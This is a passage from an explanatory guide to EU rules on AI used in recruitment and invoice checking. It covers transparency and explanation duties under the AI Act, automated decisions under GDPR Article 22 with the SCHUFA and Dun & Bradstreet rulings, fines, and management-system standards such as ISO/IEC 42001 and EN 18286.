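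The article does not specify when the notice must be given or much of what it must contain. Recital 93 adds that the notice should state the system's intended purpose and the type of decision, and that deployers should mention the right to an explanation. The sensible time to give notice is before the person applies. A notice sent with the rejection would fit the wording less well, because the article refers to people who "are subject to" the system, and it would come too late for someone who wanted to make a certificate easier for the software to find.

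### When can someone demand an explanation?

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They can claim it from the deployer, so the employer cannot simply refer an applicant to the vendor. The right depends on several conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
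- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the person's own view, so an applicant does not have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation. Rejection for a job is also likely to be significant enough. The first condition, that the decision was based on the system's output, is the most open to dispute. In the workflow described earlier, the recruiter records a provisional view before seeing the score. If that view was "do not invite" and the score changed nothing, the employer could argue that it did not base the decision on the output. The employer cannot argue this about applicants whose applications nobody read because the module ranked them too low, so they have the strongest claim to an explanation.

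EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86, which applies only where EU law does not already provide for one. The GDPR separately gives people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions. Article 86 does not give a right to a new decision or set a deadline for answering.

The starting date of Article 86 is also debatable. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, but Article 86 is in the separate chapter on remedies, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not yet apply to Annex III systems, so a request made today may have no legal basis. An employer that can answer such a request would still be wise to do so, if only to find out whether its logs contain enough information.

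### When must a chat assistant identify itself?

Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems with a notice telling people that they are dealing with AI. The duty covers old systems as well as new ones, but only if they interact directly with people. The European Commission excludes "backend decision-support systems" whose users see the output but cannot interact with the system directly, such as a system that only shows a recruiter a score.

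If the vendor adds a box where recruiters can ask why an applicant scored 69, the module becomes interactive. Even then, the vendor may not need a notice, because Article 50 makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. The Commission's examples include an internal assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI, including in personnel and procurement departments. But the Commission reads the exception narrowly, and the vendor can't be sure that every customer trains its staff. A short label next to the box avoids the problem.

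A chatbot that questions applicants needs a clear notice at the start. The Commission considers it insufficient to put the information only in the terms and conditions, to call the chatbot an "assistant", or to write "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice is usually enough. It can be combined with the information required by Article 26(11), but the two have different content, because a person who knows they are talking to a chatbot may not know that software will score their application.

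If AI drafts an email and a recruiter properly reviews and sends it, Article 50(1) does not apply, because the applicant is dealing with the recruiter. It does apply if the software sends the email and the recruiter only had a chance to intervene. An agent that arranges interviews should disclose that it is an AI and name the employer it acts for.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. A score is exempt because it is a short sequence of numbers, but the Commission treats AI summaries of text as content that needs marking. The Commission exempts some internal business output that is strictly technical, stays within the company and reaches only a limited group of professionals. A summary of someone's career does not seem "strictly technical", so a vendor whose module summarises CVs should not rely on this exemption.

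The European Commission could not formally adopt these guidelines until all the translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated in November, describes them as adopted.

### What one rejected applicant should receive

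Suppose 400 people apply for a job as an accounts assistant, and the module gives one of them a score of 61. This is below the shortlist threshold of 70 and the band from 65 to 69 that recruiters also read. The applicant is not in the random sample either, so nobody opens the application before the employer fills the job.

The application form should already have carried a notice such as this:

> We use an AI system to score applications for this job from 0 to 100 and to propose a shortlist. A recruiter decides whom to invite. Recruiters do not read every application with a low score. If we reject your application, you can ask the personnel office to explain how the system affected our decision.

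If a chatbot also asks about the applicant's experience, its first message should state that it is an AI system and that the answers will contribute to the score. Article 50 does not require telling applicants about the score, but doing so keeps them from mistaking the questions for casual conversation.

The AI Act does not require reasons in the rejection itself. A good message would still be accurate about what happened:

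> We have filled the post and cannot offer you an interview. The AI system placed your application below our shortlist threshold, and no recruiter read it. You can ask us for an explanation.

Many employers would rather write that they had "carefully considered" the application. In this case that would be untrue.

The applicant then asks for an explanation. The employer uses the logs and the vendor's instructions to write the following answer:

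> The system gave your application 61 points. Recruiters read all applications with 65 points or more and a sample of the others. Because of its score, and because it was not in the sample, nobody read yours. The system found three years of bookkeeping experience in your CV but did not find an accounting certificate, which the job description asked for. We estimate that this lowered your score by about six points. In the vendor's tests, the system left out 22% of suitable applicants. You can tell us if it missed something in your CV. We will then correct the record, and a recruiter will read your application if a similar post becomes vacant.

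The applicant does have the certificate, but the CV gives only its abbreviation. With those six points the score would have been 67, still below the threshold but high enough for a recruiter to read the application. The explanation revealed a mistake that the applicant could not have discovered from the rejection and the employer would probably have missed.

This answer goes further than Article 86 clearly requires, since the article does not mention scores, error rates or another reading. But telling the applicant only that "AI supported our recruiters" would be false here, and would not help them understand the decision. The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, whether or not they have received an explanation, or pursue a claim under discrimination or data-protection law.

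### What are the penalties?

A business that breaches its duties under Article 26 or Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a customer that has become a provider and neglects the provider's duties. The maximum is €60 million for a group with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3% of that turnover is only €6 million.

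Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower of the two limits. An employer with a turnover of €10 million could therefore face a fine of up to €300,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment also extends tailored penalty caps to small mid-caps, which are larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. The European Commission's guidelines mention the lower limit only for small and medium-sized enterprises, so a small mid-cap should check the amended Article 99 before relying on that limit.

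These are maximums. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and what the company did to limit the harm. A company that failed to tell 50,000 applicants about the module for two years would presumably be fined more than one that left the notice off one vacancy.

Article 99 sets no specific EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of Article 4 (staff training), Article 27 (impact assessments) or Article 86 (explanations of decisions). Penalties for these breaches therefore depend on national rules and may differ between member states. An employer operating in several countries could be fined in one for refusing an explanation and only ordered to provide it in another.

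## When does data-protection law treat a recommendation as the decision?

Data-protection law treats an automated recommendation as the decision when the people who receive it rely on it so heavily that it largely settles the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice set out this rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. A reviewer who really weighs other evidence will usually keep a case outside the rule, but the court did not specify how much weight the reviewer must give it.

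The judgment interprets Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer that uses the recruitment module must already comply with that article, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties start only in December 2027. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The accounts module will rarely raise the issue, because the GDPR protects people and the suppliers are companies.

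### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU divides it into three conditions, and the article applies only if a case meets all of them:

- There is a decision. The CJEU interprets this term broadly, so it includes measures that affect a person as well as formal legal acts.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
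- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble also mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

The CJEU calls the rule "a prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the rule is worded as a "right". If the recruitment module rejected applicants by itself, the employer could be in breach even if nobody complained.

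There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights and require measures against errors and discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

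None of the exceptions fits ordinary recruitment well. An employer with 400 applications would struggle to show that automatic rejections are necessary, because recruiters can read that many. An employer with 50,000 applications for ten posts has a better argument. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who fears losing a chance at the job is hardly free to refuse.

A decision covered by Article 22 remains covered even if the employer offers a human review afterwards. The right to human intervention is a safeguard for automated decisions that are otherwise lawful, so the employer would still need an exception.

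### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate, for example, the probability that the person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

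SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Many vendors of decision support could make the same argument. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

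The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit score is itself a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The score was based solely on automated processing because SCHUFA produced it automatically, by profiling. It also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

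A bank employee who properly considers an application can prevent the decision from being solely automated only if the decision is the refusal. If it is the score, the software has already produced it before the employee gets involved, and the employee's judgement matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

The CJEU also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain the logic but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The safeguards in Article 22 would also not apply to the scoring, even though it largely determined who received a loan.

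As a result, the GDPR prohibits this kind of scoring unless an exception applies. The only national law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was a German provision on the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left it to decide that question. The CJEU added that national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy.

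### How much reliance is too much?

The CJEU ruled on a score that nearly always led to refusal. It did not set a percentage, and did not have to decide what happens when staff weigh the score against other evidence. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The same score could therefore be treated differently if lenders used it differently.

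Suppose a commercial bank refuses almost all applicants who score below 500, while a savings bank examines such applicants' accounts and lends to 40% of them. The score is probably a decision at the commercial bank but not at the savings bank. This is awkward for the credit agency, because its duties depend on how its customers use the score. It would need to ask them, and perhaps limit that use by contract.

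The finding in SCHUFA concerned insufficient scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still examine applicants with a high one. The score may then be a decision for the people it excludes but only one piece of evidence about the others. The same applies to the recruitment module if recruiters choose carefully among shortlisted applicants but never read most of the other applications.

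A high rate of agreement does not prove that staff are following the score. Suppose bank employees refuse 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores. The score changed very little if they would have refused 95 anyway, but it probably led to 37 more refusals if they would have refused only 60. The CJEU did not distinguish between these cases, and a court might find "almost all" sufficient in both. Still, the bank would have a much better defence in the first case if it could show what its employees thought before they saw the scores. The workflow described earlier, in which recruiters record a provisional view first, would give an employer this evidence.

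It is also debatable whether SCHUFA applies when a company scores people itself. The judgment concerned a credit agency that scored a borrower for a separate lender, and the argument about a gap in protection relies on that separation. An employer that runs the recruitment module for its own vacancies is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so applicants know whom to ask. The employer could argue that only the rejection is a decision, but this would help only if a recruiter had actually considered the application. Otherwise, the rejection itself would be solely automated.

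### What regulators count as meaningful human involvement

In guidelines revised in 2018, before SCHUFA, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without actually influencing the result.

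For the recruitment module, authority means the recruiter can invite an applicant with a score of 41 without asking a manager. Competence means the recruiter knows the job well enough to judge the CV. Considering all the relevant data means reading the application, not only the module's summary. A recruiter with thirty seconds per application may have the authority and competence but not the time to use them.

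The guidelines also give the example of software that produces what is in effect a recommendation. If a person reviews it and takes account of other factors in the final decision, that decision is not solely automated. After SCHUFA, however, a court could still treat the score as the decision if an employee glances at other factors but refuses almost everyone with a low score.

The table applies the guidelines and SCHUFA to different ways of using the module. Each row assumes that rejection affects the applicant significantly.

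| What happens to an applicant below the threshold | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The software sends a rejection and nobody reads the application | Yes |
| The software sends a rejection, but the applicant can ask for a human review | Yes, because the review comes after the decision |
| A recruiter approves all the rejections with one click | Yes, because the recruiter has no actual influence on the result |
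| A recruiter opens every CV for a few seconds and has never departed from the score | Probably |
| A recruiter reads the CV, forms a view, then sees the score and sometimes departs from it | Probably not |

A recommendation can count as the decision for one applicant but not for another applying for the same job. In the earlier example, recruiters carefully read the applications with scores from 65 to 69, but nobody read the one with a score of 61. The employer would probably have breached Article 22 for that applicant, regardless of how it treated the others, unless it could rely on an exception. Accurately telling applicants that recruiters do not read every application makes the process more transparent but does not make it lawful.

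This is a strong reason not to automatically reject applications that no one has read. The employer could have recruiters briefly read every application, or use the module only to set the reading order. But the order also amounts to a decision if recruiters always stop after the first hundred.

The authorities expect companies to record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. The GDPR requires such an assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A statement that "a recruiter makes the final decision" would be weak evidence of human involvement, and much less convincing than figures on how long recruiters spend on applications and how often they depart from the score.

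### What must a person learn about the logic?

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to inform people about the processing without being asked. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person, and Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere. Article 15 lets people request information later. For decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

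In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to add to what it had already told CK.

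In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. The agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her a €10 contract. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it because it thought the agency had done enough. CK then sued the city, and the court hearing her case asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose.

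An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a list of disclosures, including CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which data the controller used and how the data led to the result, since otherwise they cannot contest it effectively. The controller must explain this even when its model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement, because neither is concise or easy to understand.

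The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The following fictitious explanation takes this approach:

> Your credit score was 480, and the operator requires 500. We calculated the score from your age, your address and your payment record over the past three years. Two late payments in 2024 lowered it the most. With only one late payment, your score would have been 505. If any of this data is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it and recalculate your score.

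CK could use this explanation to challenge a late payment that was not hers, which she could hardly do with a page of mathematics. But many changes could have raised her score above 500, and the controller chooses which one to mention. It might mention the late payments and leave out that she would also have scored 505 at an address across the street. An honest explanation therefore needs to include all the factors that mattered most, including any that could embarrass the company.

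The explanation must also describe the processing that actually took place. If the agency showed CK one score and gave the operator a different one, it has to explain the difference. Untested reasons written by a language model may therefore not meet this requirement.

### Can a company refuse because of trade secrets?

A controller cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling the information a trade secret. The CJEU requires the controller to give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores may have.

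National law cannot decide in advance whether protecting a trade secret outweighs a person's right to access their data, because the balance depends on the individual case. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied people this access if it would endanger a trade secret.

This arrangement protects companies better than it may seem, because most people do not need the exact weights to understand a refusal, and a company that explains its decision well may never have to show its formula to anyone. It can be slow for the individual. CK complained to an authority before October 2019, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

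An employer that buys the recruitment module may not know the vendor's secrets, so the contract should require the vendor to help with explanations and, in a dispute, to give the authority or court what it needs.

### What applies when a person really decides?

If a reviewer makes a real decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and the person affected may not have a right to an explanation of the logic under Article 15. Article 15 grants that right "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which allows for other cases but does not clearly include them. Article 86 of the AI Act may provide a right to an explanation instead, because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output.

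The rest of the GDPR still applies to the recruitment module. The employer must tell applicants that it profiles them and uses the profile in its decision. Applicants can obtain a copy of their data, including the score, and have mistakes corrected. If the employer relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for the scoring, applicants can also object for reasons specific to their situation. The employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

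If the module missed an applicant's certificate, the applicant could therefore find the mistake and have it corrected, even if a recruiter had read the CV. But the GDPR would not clearly entitle the applicant to know how many points they lost because of it.

### How this differs from the AI Act's test

Under the AI Act, the test is whether a system could "materially influence" decisions, which it can do without largely settling them. Providers apply that test to the intended purpose before they sell the system. Whether Article 22 applies depends instead on what happens in the individual case. An employer can therefore take its decisions outside Article 22 by having recruiters review applications properly, but this does not change the module's class under the AI Act.

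Systems can fall under one law and not the other, as the table shows.

| System | AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment module whose scores recruiters weigh against their own reading of every CV | High-risk | Probably does not apply |
| Hand-written rule that automatically rejects applicants without a degree | Probably not an AI system | Applies |
| AI system that detects financial fraud and automatically closes customers' accounts | Outside the high-risk entry on credit | Applies |
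| Credit score of an individual that lenders almost always follow | High-risk | Applies |

Even old, simple software can raise the problem. The hand-written rule processes personal data automatically and can leave someone without a job, and Article 22 does not require the software to be intelligent. An employer that replaced the module with a simple filter to avoid the AI Act could face a bigger problem under the GDPR.

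The fraud system cancels contracts, which has legal effects. The bank may still be allowed to use it if EU or national law authorises it, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a use that such a law can authorise. Without such a law, the bank would need another exception or an employee who properly examines each case before the account closes.

### What has become of the plan to change Article 22?

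In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The AI part became law in July 2026, but the data-protection part is still under negotiation.

According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that criticises the change, the proposal would have turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Banks could then have automated loan decisions more easily, even if they had employees who could make them.

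The member states' first compromise text, from February 2026, appeared to remove the change to Article 22, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. But a weaker version of the amendment returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second compromise text, says that the text preserves the prohibition and leaves the three exceptions unchanged. The preamble keeps the Commission's idea about contracts, and would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken without automation.

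Courts can use a preamble to interpret an article, but not to override it. The clarification would help a lender more than an employer, because the employer would still have to show why it needs to reject applicants automatically. People would also keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The April note proposes no change to when a score counts as a decision, so its version would leave the SCHUFA ruling intact.

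The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A few days later, Parliament was reported not to have one yet (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The negotiations that follow could still change the wording, and the current Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

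## What do management-system standards require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide how it will manage its AI systems, put people in charge of that work and check regularly that the work is done. A certificate shows that an outside auditor examined these arrangements and found they met the standard, but it does not show how accurate the organisation's AI systems are.

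Certificates matter most for products such as the accounts module, which suggests holding certain supplier invoices. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not cover the module and data-protection law rarely applies to it, so a certificate may be the only outside check a customer can ask for.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is open to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. Suppose a wholesaler that uses the accounts module wants a certificate. It receives 20,000 invoices a month, and the module suggests holding 500 of them.

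The wholesaler first decides which activities its management system will cover, and writes this scope down. It must consider what its AI systems are for, what the law requires and what interested parties expect. Interested parties are those who believe a decision affects them, including suppliers, but the wholesaler chooses which of their expectations to address. It also has a lot of freedom over the scope, and could get a certificate that covers its customer chatbot but not its accounts department.

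Top management has to adopt an AI policy, provide the necessary resources and make someone responsible for reporting on how the management system performs. The finance director can delegate the work to the IT department, but is still responsible for making sure it has enough staff.

The wholesaler next assesses the risks. It might list three: the module holds a valid invoice and the supplier is paid late, the module misses a forged invoice, and the clerks stop checking. The wholesaler estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, then decides what to do about it. ISO/IEC leave the organisation to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

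A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. This goes further than the law requires for the accounts module. The suppliers are companies, but if the wholesaler holds a haulier's €18,000 invoice for three weeks, the haulier's four drivers may be paid late.

The wholesaler records its choice of measures in a statement of applicability. It compares its measures with the 38 reference controls in Annex A of the standard and gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. It may also add controls of its own. Because it bought the module, it could reasonably leave out most of the controls on developing AI. It would struggle to justify leaving out event logs, because without them nobody could later find out why it held an invoice.

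Once the system is running, the wholesaler has to audit itself at planned intervals, using people who do not check their own work. Suppose its rules require clerks to write down a reason for every hold. The internal auditor looks at 40 held invoices and finds that 12 have the same reason, "flagged by module". The clerks must go back to those 12 invoices. The wholesaler must also deal with the cause, which is that the software fills in the reason field automatically. It has the software changed to leave the field blank, and the auditor checks another sample a month later. Management reviews the results and decides whether anything else needs to change.

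### Which controls concern information and human oversight?

None of the 38 controls has human oversight as its title. The accompanying guidance covers it, mainly under the controls on information for users and on responsible use. It suggests telling users when and how to override the system, and having human reviewers with the authority to do so. Organisations do not have to justify departing from the guidance, so an auditor could not fail the wholesaler just for organising its oversight differently.

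The table shows what an auditor might ask the wholesaler for.

| Control | Evidence for the accounts module |
|---|---|
| Information for users | The clerks' guide, with the vendor's error rates and instructions for releasing an invoice |
| Reports from outside | An address where suppliers can complain about a hold, and a record of the replies |
| Communication of incidents | A plan for warning clerks about a fault, and the message they received after the last one |
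| Processes for responsible use | The approval to use the module, and a list of who may change its settings |
| Objectives for responsible use | A target, such as a clerk's decision on every hold within two working days, and the monthly results |
| Intended use | Settings and logs showing that nobody uses the module to rate clerks or withhold freelancers' pay |
| Event logs | The module's suggestion, its version and the clerk's decision for each invoice |
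| Suppliers | The vendor's contractual duty to announce updates and help investigate errors |

The auditor would also pick a few invoices and follow them through the process. One record might show that the module flagged an invoice on 4 March because the supplier's bank details had changed, and that a clerk phoned the supplier the next day and released the payment. The auditor could ask the clerk to show how to release an invoice. If the software then required a manager's password, the auditor would have found that the clerk lacked the authority described in the guide, which was not apparent from the documents.

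Auditors do not normally check whether each decision was right. If 25 sampled invoice holds all have a proper reason and a clerk's name recorded, the process conforms, even if 22 of the invoices had nothing wrong with them.

### What do ISO/IEC 42005 and 42006 add?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to carry out impact assessments but leaves the method largely open. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on when to do an assessment, who should approve it and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer examination. It also suggests what to document, including the data, the setting in which people use the system, the parties affected, the likely benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse.

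For the accounts module, the central part could be quite short:

> Small suppliers are most at risk, because a late payment can leave them unable to pay wages. The module flags new suppliers more often than established ones. We pay any undisputed part of an invoice on time, and a clerk phones the supplier within two working days. No hold may last longer than five working days without the finance director's approval.

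ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. A bank that follows it still has to carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment under the AI Act, though it could use much of the same material for both assessments.

ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, is for the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO itself does not certify anyone. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds AI-specific rules, for example on what auditors need to know. Under the general standard, the first audit has two stages: auditors check, largely from documents, whether the organisation is ready for the second stage, and then whether its management system works as described. They return at least once a year, and the organisation needs a full recertification audit after three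 years.

A national accreditation body can check that a certification body follows these rules. But accreditation is not always compulsory, and unaccredited companies can sell certificates too. A customer should therefore check who issued the certificate and whether the issuer's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

The general standard also prohibits using a management-system certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been approved. A vendor may advertise that its company has ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but a brochure that describes the invoice module as "ISO 42001 certified" is wrong.

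### EN 18286 and the provider's duty under Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 describes how to set one up. The article lists thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and a clear allocation of responsibility. The requirement applies to the vendor of the recruitment module from December 2027, but not to the vendor of the accounts module.

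Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. In ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, quality includes what customers expect. Employers might be delighted with a recruitment module that fills jobs quickly, but it would lack quality under EN 18286 if it breached the Act's requirements on bias.

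The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives an idea of the detail, although vendors should work from the published edition because the drafters could still change the text. The vendor of the recruitment module would have to:

- define before testing which results are acceptable, using numerical limits or other verifiable measures
- link each version of the module to its instructions, its technical documentation and the customers who received it
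- monitor the module for as long as anyone uses it
- report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days at most, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for critical infrastructure

Another clause requires a vendor that cannot detect faults without its customers' help to include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use, where these are necessary to reduce risk. This could help employers, because their monitoring duties under the AI Act depend on those instructions. A vendor that follows the clause properly would leave them much less to guess.

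The draft is weaker on consulting the people affected. It describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" when a provider develops a system to recruit or manage workers, but only in an example attached to a recommendation, so a provider could skip the consultation and still conform.

### Does EN 18286 have legal effect?

The harmonised standard was cited in the Official Journal in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

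The citation is meant to give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17. As mentioned earlier, it is doubtful whether the Act allows this, and the draft adds to the doubt because it also limits the "essential requirements" to Section 2 of the high-risk chapter. Even so, the draft's annex on legal coverage includes nearly all of Article 17, along with the duty to monitor systems after sale and part of the duty to keep technical documentation. The annex omits Articles 13 and 14, which cover information for deployers and human oversight. A vendor could therefore follow the whole standard and still have to show separately that recruiters can understand and override the scores.

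Most providers do not need a certificate for their quality management system. According to Smith, they check it themselves as part of the self-assessment that the AI Act allows for most high-risk systems, but an outside body has to assess it for biometric identification. A recruitment vendor can therefore apply EN 18286, which has legal backing, without any outside review. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does involve an independent auditor, but it has no special effect under the Act.

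Article 17 lets providers adapt their quality management to the size of their organisation, so smaller vendors can keep theirs simpler as long as they maintain the required level of protection. The July amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

### Whom do the two standards protect?

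ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's objectives, and ISO/IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", an effect that can be good or bad. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 starts from harm to people. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights.

According to the sample instructions, the recruitment module left out 36% of suitable applicants with long career breaks, compared with 20% of other suitable applicants. The vendor's impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 should also identify this gap, but the vendor judges it by its own criteria and might conclude that the risk of complaints is low enough to accept. Under EN 18286, the vendor has to treat the gap as possible harm to applicants, whether or not anyone complains.

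Smith notes that ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider choose from a list of controls, but a standard written for the AI Act cannot.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Main concern | The organisation's objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
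| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and gives reasons | The provider must cover what the Act requires |
| Outside audit | Needed for an accredited certificate | Not needed for most high-risk systems |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Cited in the Official Journal for Article 17 |

EN 18286 offers little to employers and other deployers. According to StandICT.eu, the published edition is primarily for organisations that market high-risk systems or put them into service. An employer that wants a standard for its own use of the recruitment module would have to use ISO/IEC 42001.

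A vendor that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work to meet the draft of EN 18286. Several clauses in the draft, such as those on leadership and objectives, are adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, and the rule on documenting corrections is identical. An annex comparing the two standards clause by clause shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the compliance strategy or for the chapter on product changes, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The vendor would have to build most of that separately.

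### What did the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 change?

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, "without any modification" (the endorsement notice in the European edition of ISO/IEC). The approval changed the standard's formal status but not its effect under the AI Act. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. These countries include the United Kingdom and Türkiye, where the AI Act is not domestic law.

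The letters "EN" in front of the number do not show EU approval, though some vendors may present them that way, because the Commission does not carry out a legal check as part of the adoption. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European standards bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". The AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act.

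The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard could affect public tenders. When authorities ask for quality-assurance certificates, EU procurement law directs them to refer to European standards, so a town council may now find it easier to ask bidders for certification to EN ISO/IEC 42001. It would still have to accept equivalent evidence.

### What can a business follow outside the high-risk class?

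The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is a free alternative to ISO/IEC 42001. It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that use it. Its recommendations fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The framework is more explicit about human roles than the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. It recommends that organisations:

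- define and distinguish the roles of the people who work with an AI system and those who oversee it
- define, assess and document the process of human oversight
- assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that does not perform as intended
- let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes

Under the first recommendation, the wholesaler would have to define its clerks' role. NIST describes a range of arrangements, from AI systems that decide by themselves to those that give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. If the module holds an invoice automatically unless a clerk objects within a day, it does more than give the clerk an additional opinion. The wholesaler should describe the clerk's job accurately and allow enough time to object.

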